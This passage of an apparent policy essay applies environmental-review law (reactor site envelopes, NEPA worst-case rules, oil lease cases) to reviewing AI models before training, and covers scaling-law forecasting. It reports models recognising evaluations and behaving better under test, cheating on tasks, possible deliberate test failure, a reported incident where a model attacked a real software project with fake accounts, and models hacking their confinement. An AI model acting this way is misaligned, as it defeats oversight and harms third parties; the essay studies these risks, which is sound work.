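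By July 2026 the NRC staff had recommended granting TVA its construction permit, Nuclear News reported in *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026). The NRC did not compare alternative sites again in its new environmental statement because it had already compared them in the one for the early site permit. The envelope therefore saved some work, even though the reactor did not quite fit inside it.

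The argument from the site total is weak by itself, since it would make the limit for a single reactor pointless. The argument from the dose calculation is more convincing. Power and quantities of radioactive material matter mainly because of the radiation that may reach people. Once engineers have a design, they can estimate that radiation and judge whether exceeding a limit matters.

### A missile defense system with no final design

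The US Missile Defense Agency knew even less than TVA about what it would build, because it had no short list of designs to choose from. President George W. Bush had decided in 2002 that the country's missile defenses would have no final, fixed architecture. The agency would deploy what it had and keep adding to it as technology and threats changed.

The agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense System Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2007) dealt with this by dividing the system into kinds of parts: weapons, sensors, command and communications equipment, and supporting facilities. Analysts assessed the effects of developing, testing, deploying and disposing of each kind in nine types of land environment, the open ocean and the atmosphere. An official who later wanted to put a radar in a desert could start from the statement's findings on radars and deserts, then write a narrower study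 of the site. The statement also compared a system with weapons on land, at sea and in the air to one that added weapons in space, which would increase the debris in orbit.

This was more a list of separate effects than an outer limit on the system's total effects. It suited effects such as rocket exhaust and noise, which come from individual parts and can be added up. But the agency treated objections to missile defense policy as outside the statement's scope, so readers learned little about the effects of the whole system, such as whether it might encourage other countries to build more missiles.

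An AI company could write a similar catalogue of its models, tools and data. The catalogue would be easier to keep current than a description of one finished product, but less useful for finding dangers that come from combining the parts. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is much more dangerous once engineers connect it to a tool that can attack other computers, but reviewers who studied the two separately might see nothing alarming in either.

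### Worst cases and missing information

An envelope limits how large a project may become, but reviewers may still not know what a project of that size would do. CEQ's 1978 regulations required an agency that lacked important information to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how. An agency that could not get the information but wanted to proceed anyway had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable that case was.

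In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this 1978 rule to a proposed oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. It held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyze the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in the bay, although such an accident was unlikely. Under the rule, the agency had to tell readers that the probability was low, but it still had to study the accident.

Critics complained that agencies could always be made to imagine something worse, and CEQ replaced the rule in 1986. An agency that could not get the information now had to say what was missing, explain why it mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using generally accepted scientific methods. It still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in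 the 1989 ski resort case, where the appeals court had required a worst-case analysis of the harm to the mule deer. CEQ rescinded the 1986 rule along with the rest of its regulations in 2025.

In *Milne*, the "worst case" was the most harmful version of the project that the Rochdale permission allowed, while under the 1978 rule, as applied in Galveston, it was the most harmful thing that might happen if the project went ahead. An oil company cannot guarantee a limit on the harm from an accident in the way a warehouse developer can limit the size of a building.

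Both of CEQ's rules would cause trouble in an AI review. Under the 1978 rule, nearly every large model might have the same worst case, such as a terrorist using it to start a pandemic or people losing control of it. Those possibilities deserve study, but repeating them in every review would not show whether this year's model was more dangerous than last year's. Under the 1986 rule, a developer could argue that there was little to evaluate because scientists had no generally accepted method for estimating such risks. That argument would be strongest for the newest abilities, which reviewers know least about.

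A sensible rule for AI would keep the disclosures required in 1986. Where no accepted method existed, it would also require the developer to describe the worst outcome that the proposed limits left possible, and to say which limit would prevent something worse. That would connect the worst outcome to a particular decision. For example, a reviewer could ask how much harm a model might do in eight hours without supervision, and whether an hourly human check would reduce it.

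### An envelope for an AI model

The table below is an invented example of an AI envelope. It covers training and the first months of internal use, and compares the limits with what a company proposes to do.

| Feature | Limit | Proposal | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and post-training | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Types of data | No laboratory data on making pathogens more dangerous | Such data filtered out | Yes |
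| Tool access | Can run code on a sealed network, with no internet | Same | Yes |
| Autonomy | 8 hours of work between human checks | 24 hours | **No** |
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 12,000 | Yes |
| Security of the weights | At most 20 people able to copy them | 14 people | Yes |
| Permitted users | Staff and 500 vetted outside testers | Staff and 200 testers | Yes |

Computing is the easiest of these features to measure. The proposed 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 days on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. It is harder to show that a filter has removed all the forbidden data from trillions of words, so the envelope would also need to specify how auditors will sample the data and how much error they will tolerate. Counting the people who can copy the weights is useful, but it doesn't measure how well the weights are protected from hackers. A security limit would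 also specify which kinds of attack the company's defenses must withstand, and require someone to test those defenses.

Even a reasonable limit on the number of copies does not fix the amount of work they can do. If each copy works around the clock at five times human speed, 20,000 copies do as much work in a day as 300,000 people working eight hours each. If engineers double the model's speed, the same 20,000 copies do the work of 600,000 people. A limit on the total computing used to *run* the model would be harder to get around, though engineers could still find ways to get more work from the same computing.

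The proposal exceeds one limit, because the company wants the model to work for 24 hours without a human check. The company can reduce the period to eight hours and go ahead. Or it can ask for a variance, as TVA did, and show that the effects would still be within those the reviewers assessed, perhaps because an independent monitoring system can stop the model at any time. If it cannot show that, the reviewers have to study the new combination before the company uses the model this way. Training could go ahead in the meantime if the permit clearly says that the autonomy limit applies only once the model is at work.

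The company should not be able to justify exceeding one limit by being well below the others. Using 20 percent less computing than allowed does not make 16 more unsupervised hours safe. Reviewers could accept a trade between two features if they had already studied it and found, for instance, that 5,000 copies working for 16 hours were no riskier than 20,000 working for eight. Otherwise, each limit has to apply separately, and a change in one may require reviewers to re-examine how it interacts with the others.

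Exceeding the limit on computing would raise a different problem. Suppose the company finishes the planned training and then wants to add 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations of post-training, for a total of 3.3 × 10²⁶. It would have to stop at the limit, save a checkpoint and apply for a variance. The extra 10 percent might make very little difference. But the reviewers could not settle the matter as the NRC did at Clinch River, because nobody can calculate the added danger from extra computing the way engineers can calculate the dose from a release of iodine.

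### Why the largest model may not be the most dangerous

An envelope works best when making a project larger in any respect never makes it less harmful. Let *x* be the list of a project's features, *m* the list of their maximum values, and *H*(*x*) the harm. When that condition holds, *H*(*x*) ≤ *H*(*m*) for every project within the limits, so reviewers can assess *m* alone. They also need a complete list of the features that matter and a way to estimate *H*(*m*) before anyone builds the project.

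Buildings meet these conditions fairly well. Kingsway's consultants explained that any significant effect on the view would come from the buildings' overall bulk and that wall details would matter little, so they could work out the effect of a 25-meter warehouse before anyone had designed it. Reactors meet the conditions less well. The BWRX-300's releases were higher than the surrogate plant's for some substances and much lower for others, but the NRC could put them all on a common scale by calculating the dose.

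AI models meet the conditions poorly. Prediction error falls in a regular way as computing increases, a pattern known as a scaling law, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. A model trained with half the permitted computing might be more dangerous than one at the limit if its engineers used better methods. The list of features is also incomplete because it leaves out new training methods, and nobody can set a maximum for a method that hasn't been invented.

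There is also no good surrogate for the largest permitted model. TVA's engineers could describe a plant larger than any they expected to build and calculate its effects from known physics. AI evaluators can test only models that exist, and the company's previous model is usually less capable than the one it is planning. Its test results therefore give a rough minimum for what the new model will be able to do, but setting an envelope requires a maximum.

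A limit on computing power is still useful because it stops a company from getting approval for a modest training run and then carrying out one ten times larger. But staying below the limit is not evidence that a model is safe.

### Limiting exposure instead

A defender of the AI envelope can reply that reviewers do not need to know how capable a model is if they can limit what it affects. Biologists similarly handle an unfamiliar microbe in a secure laboratory until they know how dangerous it is. The limits on tools, copies, users and security would contain a model in the same way. If only 200 vetted testers can use the model and the company records everything they do, it cannot advise a million strangers, however good its advice might be.

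This is the best argument for the method. It means the most useful limits are those on access, which a company can set before training and keep in force until evaluators have tested the finished model. It also makes the worst case easier to assess, because reviewers can examine each route by which the model could affect the outside world and ask what it could do by that route.

The argument is weaker when the barrier's strength depends on the ability that nobody has measured. Unlike a microbe, which does not look for mistakes in a laboratory's ventilation system, a model that is good at hacking might find a flaw in the software that confines it. Reviewers would then need to know something about the model's hacking ability before they could trust the limit, which was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Barriers that do not depend on software, such as keeping the model physically disconnected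 from the internet, reduce this problem but make the model less useful.

Theft of the weights is a more serious failure because it removes nearly all the limits at once. A thief can give the model any tools, run it for as long as they like, let anyone use it, and ignore the company's limit of 20,000 copies. If the envelope permitted weak security, reviewers would therefore have to assess the other features as if they had no limits. The same is true if the company plans to publish the weights.

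Limiting the number of users works well against harms that grow with the number of people involved, such as mass fraud. It works poorly where one success is enough, since a single tester with the right training might use the model to make a biological weapon. Even if the model stays inside the company, its output can affect people outside, because programmers may put its code into products used by millions of people and managers may follow its advice.

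Exposure limits are also usually temporary, because companies build models to sell them. Each time the company adds users or tools, it gives up some of the protection that made the model's unknown abilities tolerable. An AI envelope therefore also needs a limit on ability itself, to serve the purpose that the dose limit served at Clinch River. For example, the company could not connect the model to the internet if tests showed that the model could break into a well-defended network without help. Evaluators cannot apply such a limit until there is a model to test, so before training, reviewers would have only a forecast of the model's abilities.

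## Forecasting capabilities before and during training

The most reliable forecast a developer can make before training is of the model's loss, its average prediction error. The developer fits a curve to the losses of small test models and extends it to the planned size. This curve is called a scaling law, but it describes only a pattern that has held so far.

### The formula for loss

The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 after training more than 400 models:

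*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

- *L* is the loss. A model with loss *L* gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of *e*⁻ᴸ, on a geometric average.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every word that people write.
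- *A* and *a* describe how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how fast that part shrinks as *N* grows.
- *B* and *b* do the same for the limited amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colors of the dots in a published chart. They found that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658.

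Hoffmann's team used its results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or about 20 per parameter. With the corrected constants, the size term is 482.01 divided by (7 × 10¹⁰) to the power 0.3478, which is 0.0815. The text term, calculated the same way, is 0.0752. Adding both to the constant 1.8172 gives a predicted loss of about 1.974.

Suppose the company in the envelope example puts all of its 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations into the main training run. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so at 20 tokens per parameter the company can train a model of 1.41 trillion parameters on 28.3 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0286 + 0.0250, or about 1.871. The run uses about 400 times as much computing as Chinchilla's did, and the typical probability of the correct next token rises from 13.9 percent to 15.4 percent.

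The third decimal place in these results is mostly meaningless. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the formula to 217 of the same experiments and gets yet another set of constants. The table applies each set of constants to the same two models.

| Constants | *E* | Loss of Chinchilla | Loss of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's originals | 1.693 | 1.921 | 1.785 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 1.974 | 1.871 |
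| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 2.023 | 1.942 |

The forecasts for the new model differ by 0.16, which is more than the improvement any of them predicts. This is an unfairly hard test, because the 217 experiments each used less than 10²¹ operations and the new run is at least 240,000 times larger. A developer would start from its own recent models, which are much closer in size to the new one.

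Even then, a single curve can obscure a lot of uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of published training results, fitted each in the usual way, and then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data. The most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in how much computing they predicted would be needed to reach a given loss. Some of this difference came from poor fitting, which better software can fix. But in an artificial data set, two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. These are the extremes of what the data allow, so the usual error should be smaller. A developer could give reviewers the whole range of curves that fit, and finding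 that range would take almost no computing compared with the training run.

### Why loss does not settle ability

Loss is an average over everything in the text, from commas to the steps of a proof. A model could learn to do something rare and dangerous, such as designing a toxin, with hardly any effect on that average. A typical probability of 15.4 percent therefore doesn't show whether the new model can do it.

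In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, stayed flat, or stayed low and then rose sharply. That last pattern should worry a safety reviewer most, because the small models' scores give no warning of it.

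The pattern for a single task could also change with the experiment's details. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's models and improved steadily in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used other people's data, mostly from models far smaller than today's, so the 39 percent figure may not hold for other models. They also expect better methods to remove some of the irregularity. Developers still worry about irregularity in the largest models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

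### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Another approach is to extrapolate test scores directly, without using loss. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, predicting the model's average success on a set of programming problems from the scores of models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. The average followed a smooth curve, though success on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew.

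The most careful recent attempt is by researchers at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve common tests. They found that a simple formula fits the scores:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ

Here *Q* is the share of correct answers, *C* is the computing used in training, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, *Q* was first adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. The constants were fitted on models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, then used to predict the scores of models up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics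 problems.

That is good enough to be useful, because a developer whose last model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations would have to extrapolate only sixfold to forecast a planned run of 2.4 × 10²⁶. However, the largest model in the Apple experiments took about 4 × 10²² operations, one six-thousandth of the planned run, and nobody has published an equally careful check at the larger size.

The method also cannot forecast performance on tasks at which every small model fails. Krajewski and colleagues left out any result less than 5 points better than guessing, because such scores are too noisy to fit. This is statistically sensible, but it removes all the results for those tasks. If no existing model can plan a working cyberattack on a power grid, for example, the formula has no data from which to predict when one will.

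The Apple team's success is compatible with the 39 percent that Lourie and colleagues found, because the team used one basic design, controlled its training data, and chose well-known tests. A developer that uses the same recipe for its small models and its large one is in a similar position. Its forecasts become less reliable when it changes the design or the data, as companies often do between generations.

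More flexible curves help somewhat. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network trained on the past scores of public models to predict how scores tend to develop. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. It too needs earlier scores.

### Forecasting what agents can do

Many of the worst dangers involve agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks by themselves. Agents' test scores depend on much more than the main training run.

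*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting models' test scores. It checked each method on 38 existing models by fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method that could be applied to the newest models used a straight line to predict a model's rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a test score. The ratings came from a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The method's typical error on the best models of their time was 9.5 percentage points. Replacing the release date with the amount of computing used in training raised the error to 19.7 points.

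A February 2025 forecast used the two-step method to predict January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair faults in real software. It predicted 54 percent for agents with simple tools and 87 percent for the best ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best independently measured score had reached 96 to 97 percent by July 2026. This is only a loose check because it came six months after the forecast date, but the higher forecast was at least roughly right and may have been a little low.

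This kind of forecast gives reviewers a fair idea of what the best agents will be able to do at a given time, but it cannot distinguish between two companies' planned models, because models with the same release date get the same prediction. It also fails once a test becomes too easy, since a score of 97 percent has almost no room to rise.

### What testing a checkpoint adds

Once training is under way, evaluators can test a checkpoint of the actual model instead of extrapolating from smaller models. But a raw checkpoint follows instructions badly, so it will usually fail an agent test even if it has the relevant knowledge. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that ordinary programming tests, which can be run on raw checkpoints, are very inconsistent predictors of how well a checkpoint will later perform as an agent.

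Researchers tried several ways around this in 2026. One is to learn how early scores relate to later ability within the same training run. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes small models that engineers sampled every 50,000 training steps. They gave each checkpoint 20 simple tests, the same post-training, and then a test of tool use. Using only the checkpoints from before step 500,000, they fitted a formula that predicted tool use from the 20 simple test scores. Its predictions followed the measured results for later checkpoints. Engineers can then use the formula to predict a new checkpoint's tool use without post-training it.

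Evaluators can also adapt the agent software so that a raw model can use it. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) does this for software and research tasks. The adapted tests could still distinguish checkpoints from the same run when scores on standard tests had almost stopped changing. An evaluator who relied on the standard tests might have concluded that the model had stopped improving.

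A method that takes less compute is to let the checkpoint try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts will almost always fail it on a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent attempts (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). This matters because reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for correct solutions, can turn a rare success into a common one. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), checkpoints that did better over many attempts generally also did better after reinforcement learning.

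A model's ability to recognize good answers may help predict how well it will perform after further training, even before it can produce good answers itself. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) scores pre-trained models on how well they tell better answers from worse ones. In a check with three models on health questions, their ranking after reinforcement learning broadly matched their ranking on those scores. A model with 4 billion parameters learned faster than one with 7 billion, which is another reason not to treat size as a measure of danger.

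Most of these experiments used small models, and their methods are better at ranking checkpoints than at setting an upper limit on how capable one could become. They also rely on engineers already knowing how they will do the post-training. Still, they make checkpoint reviews worthwhile. An evaluator could compare this month's checkpoint with last month's, or with the developer's previous model at the same stage, and ask for a closer look if the model is improving faster than forecast.

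Early testing also finds problems while there is still time to act on them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, although a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before then. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, has an interest in earlier access. But *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes a similar view and warns that risks are now emerging during development.

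### What a checkpoint test misses

The largest gap in forecasting capabilities is post-training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one of its models' scores on a difficult high-school mathematics contest from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. An evaluator who had seen only the first score could reasonably have called the model weak at mathematics. Gains this large are not typical of every subject. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which includes much of computer hacking, since an attack either works or fails.

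Better tools can produce a similar jump without any change to the model. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a simple set of tools and got about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The best public system built on the same model scored 62.2 percent. It had more elaborate software, instructions suited to the test, and probably more computing power. An evaluator who used the simple version would have wrongly concluded that the model was below a limit of 50 percent.

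More computing at the time of use also makes a model more capable. DeepSeek's score rose from 71.0 to 86.7 percent when the model answered each question 64 times and the researchers took its most common answer. Krajewski and colleagues found that on programming problems, extra attempts gave a larger benefit to models trained with more computing. So an evaluator who measures the benefit of repeated attempts on a small model will tend to underestimate it for a large one.

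Evaluators may also lack enough time or hard enough tests. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. It judged the model probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had supplied some further evidence. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the successor, Mythos 5.1, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests, with only a few tests of its own.

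I don't think that work was careless, and METR described both assessments as preliminary. It does mean that anyone who reports that "evaluators found no dangerous ability" should also report which tools the evaluators gave the model, how many attempts it had, and how long they worked. A success is much easier to interpret than a failure, because a model that failed might have succeeded if the evaluators had tried one more good idea.

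### Models that recognize tests

A newer problem is that models often notice when they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs of one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (published December 2, 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A year earlier, Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) gave rates of 1 to 2 percent for an older Claude model and 20.6 percent for some experimental ones. The tests were different, so the three rates do not form a proper trend, but the increase is fairly clear.

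A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result, just as a careful employee might wonder whether a strange email is a security drill and handle it properly either way. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that recognizing a test influenced a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the company did not report how much better or worse the model behaved as a result.

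A small independent experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with one line saying that the task was part of a test of behavior. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

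Even after a serious incident, it is hard to tell whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize the test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when researchers replayed the situation, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is correct.

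A reassuring result is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have done worse. If an unsafe model would recognize the test and behave well during it, passing tells us very little, and repeating the test adds hardly anything. Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model might fail on purpose. Bad results are much more informative. After replaying the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, advised evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that everything is simulated. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

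Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, compare its behavior in tests with records of real use, or suppress its recognition of tests. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing recognition increased hidden misbehavior, which suggests that some earlier good behavior occurred because the model recognized it was being tested. Until these methods are better established, reviewers should give a behavioral test that finds no problems less weight than they would have given it two years ago.

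The table shows how much confidence the evidence supports at each stage. The ratings are judgments based on the assumption that evaluators are competent and have proper access.

| Question | Before training | At a checkpoint | After post-training | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the training loss be? | High for a run a few times larger than the last; low for one hundreds of times larger | Measured directly | Already known | Already known |
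| How will it score on tests that smaller models partly pass? | Fairly high if the recipe stays the same | High for simple tests | Measured directly | Already known |
| Will it have abilities that smaller models lack? | Very low | Low to moderate | High if the ability appears in a test; moderate at best if it does not | Higher, as more people try |
| How good an agent will it be? | Moderate for the industry's best models; low for one planned model | Moderate for ranking checkpoints; low for an upper limit | Fairly high with the tools tested | High for common tasks |
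| What could others add with better tools and more computing? | Very low | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate, and changing as methods improve |
| Will it behave well when it does not suspect a test? | Very low | Low | Low if it often recognizes tests | Moderate, if someone monitors real use |

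## What may be left to a later stage

Before training, reviewers can say very little about abilities that no smaller model has, so they will have to leave many of the most important questions for later. Broadly, environmental law allows this as long as nobody can yet give a useful answer and nothing that happens in the meantime closes off the choice the answer is meant to inform. American judges worked out much of this in disputes over oil leases, because an oil company normally leases land before anyone knows whether there is oil under it.

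### Leases that kept the power to refuse

In 1980 the US Forest Service received applications for oil and gas leases in the Palisades, a 247,000-acre roadless area in Idaho and Wyoming. It decided that leasing did not need a full impact statement. It reasoned that signing a lease disturbs nothing, that few leases lead to drilling, and that officials would study each drilling plan when a company submitted one.

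The leases on the most sensitive land, such as steep slopes and the habitat of endangered animals, contained a "no surface occupancy" clause, which barred the company from using the surface until the Forest Service approved a specific activity. The leases on about 28,000 other acres let the government put reasonable conditions on drilling and road building but not forbid them. The Sierra Club conceded on appeal that the no-occupancy leases were harmless in themselves and objected only to the others.

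In *Sierra Club v. Peterson*, Judge MacKinnon (1983) ruled for the Sierra Club. An agency has to assess effects "at the point of commitment", and for the ordinary leases that point was the signing, because afterward the government could no longer forbid drilling. MacKinnon did not accept that the small chance of drilling made the leases insignificant. The government's lawyer had told the court that there was "a very fine line between preclusion and strict control", and the decision depended on the difference between the two.

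MacKinnon let the government choose between writing a full statement before leasing and waiting for actual drilling plans. If it waited, it had to keep the power to forbid all activity until the plans arrived and the power to reject any plan with unacceptable effects. Otherwise, companies could start work before the government had assessed the effects, or go ahead with a plan even after it had found the effects unacceptable.

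Five years later, Judge Norris (1988) applied the same distinction in *Conner v. Burford* to 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana, where the government had sold about 709 leases. Only 57 had a no-occupancy clause covering all their land, and around 500 had one covering part of it. Norris compared a full no-occupancy lease to a right of first refusal, because the company had bought priority over other companies but no right to drill. An ordinary lease gave up the option of doing nothing, so a later impact statement would compare alternatives when the most important one was no longer available. The government argued that it could not study effects until it saw drilling plans, which Norris called a proposal to "approve now and ask questions later".

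The trial judge in the case had distrusted even the no-occupancy clause. The judge's opinion, printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), warned that officials might study one tract at a time, find each harmless, and so permit "a piecemeal invasion of the forests". Norris replied that lifting the clause would itself be a commitment requiring a statement, and that the government had conceded that each later review must consider the combined effects of all the leases. This argument depends on officials keeping their promises. Norris said that a court could not assume that they would break them, but someone designing a review for a private company has no reason to be so trusting.

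An agency that keeps the power to refuse later must still consider refusing at the start. In *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel* (1988), a dispute over 19 Montana leases reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, the same appeals court held that officials must consider not leasing at all, even where a lease needs no impact statement.

### When nobody can know the effects yet

Sometimes an agency has to commit before it knows the details. The Ninth Circuit's *Northern Alaska Environmental Center v. Kempthorne* (2006) concerned 8.8 million acres of a petroleum reserve that Congress had told the government to lease. Once it had leased the land, the government could probably refuse a well in a sensitive place, but it could not forbid all drilling. Leasing was therefore an irretrievable commitment and needed a full environmental impact statement, which the government had written.

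Environmental groups complained that the statement did not study each of the 488 parcels on offer. The judges called this a "chicken or egg" problem, because nobody could know which parcels were worth drilling until companies explored them, and companies could not explore until they had leases. The government's analysts had studied two extreme scenarios. In one, companies leased half the parcels and explored them but developed nothing. In the other, they found and developed all the oil in the area. The analysts estimated how each scenario would affect water, wildlife and particular bird species. The court accepted this analysis because drilling permits would later require a study of each site.

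The Alaska case is a useful model for AI because reviewers could postpone the details without postponing the whole subject. Before a model is trained, its reviewers could assess two scenarios without predicting either one. In the first, the model is no more capable than its predecessor, and in the second, it meets the developer's most ambitious published target. If the second scenario looked unacceptable with the planned safeguards, the company would know before spending anything on the training run.

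A later study may not take the form people expect. In *BLM's Lease of Lands in Alaska's National Petroleum Reserve* (2020), the law firm Perkins Coie reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed a broad 2012 statement on managing the reserve to also serve as the site-specific analysis for lease sales.

Offshore drilling has more stages. The government first adopts a five-year program of proposed lease sales, then sells leases, then reviews plans for exploration and finally for production. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Department of the Interior* (Sentelle and Rogers, 2009), environmental groups and an Alaskan village brought a challenge at the first stage, against a program of 21 possible sales. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed their NEPA claims as premature, because the program gave nobody a right to drill and the government might never lease some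 of the areas.

The court struck down the program anyway, under the offshore leasing statute. That law required officials to compare the environmental sensitivity of different areas when they drew up the program, but they had relied on a study of how oil spills affect shorelines, which barely covered the open sea. They could not leave this comparison for later, because they chose among the areas at the first stage. Similarly, a developer choosing between two designs for a model has to compare their risks at that point, even if it cannot measure them precisely.

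Courts have used this reasoning to let some large questions wait. In *False Pass, Village of v. Clark* (1984), as summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter, judges did not require a worst-case analysis of oil spills before an offshore lease sale. That ruling has seemed more troubling since the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

### Questions that someone could answer now

In southwestern Oregon, a root fungus kills the Port Orford cedar, and vehicles spread it in mud along logging roads. According to vLex's *Kern v. U.S. Bureau of Land Management*, a conservation group complained that the Bureau of Land Management had twice failed to study the fungus properly, first in its plan for the whole Coos Bay district and again when it proposed a timber sale there. The bureau wanted to leave the study of the fungus to its reviews of individual sales.

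The appeals court reversed the trial judge and found both documents inadequate, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kern v. BLM* (2002) recounts. An agency has to analyze a foreseeable effect "as soon as it can reasonably be done", even if it will study the effect in more detail later. The bureau already knew how the disease spread. The timber sale's study did not properly cover other logging planned in the district, so the combined effect was missing from both documents.

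Norris had reached a similar result in the Montana case under a different law, the Endangered Species Act. Officials said they knew too little about future drilling to judge what it would do to grizzly bears and wolves, but they knew a lot about where the animals lived and how they behaved. Norris held that the Act required them to use that knowledge before leasing, even though every lease let them forbid activities that would harm an endangered species.

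California takes a stricter view under its own environmental review law. In *Vineyard Area Citizens v. City of Rancho Cordova* (2007), the state's supreme court considered a plan for more than 22,000 homes near Sacramento. The planners had identified wells to supply the first houses but were vague about where the rest of the water would come from. They promised that later phases would not go ahead without a secure supply. The court held that tiering "is not a device for deferring the identification of significant environmental impacts", and it required a discussion of the likely water sources and the effects of using them. The planners' promise could support that analysis but not replace it.

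*Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988) concerned safeguards rather than effects. A county had approved a private sewage plant on condition that the owner later commission studies and adopt whatever safeguards they recommended. A state appeals court objected that a study made after approval would have less influence and would tend to justify a decision already made. California's regulations now let an agency work out the details of a safeguard after approval if doing so earlier is impractical. The agency must commit to the safeguard, adopt a specific performance standard, and identify the kinds of measures that could meet it. An AI company's promise to "add appropriate protections before release" would not satisfy this rule, because it includes no performance standard and identifies no measures that could meet one.

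Under European law, when consent comes in stages, officials must assess environmental effects at the first, principal decision, and may leave for later only effects they cannot identify until then. The European Court of Justice set out this rule in *Wells* (2004), a case about an English quarry that had a permission from 1947 but had long been inactive. When its owners wanted to restart work, officials set new conditions without assessing the environmental effects. The court held that setting these conditions amounted to a new consent, so the rule applied.

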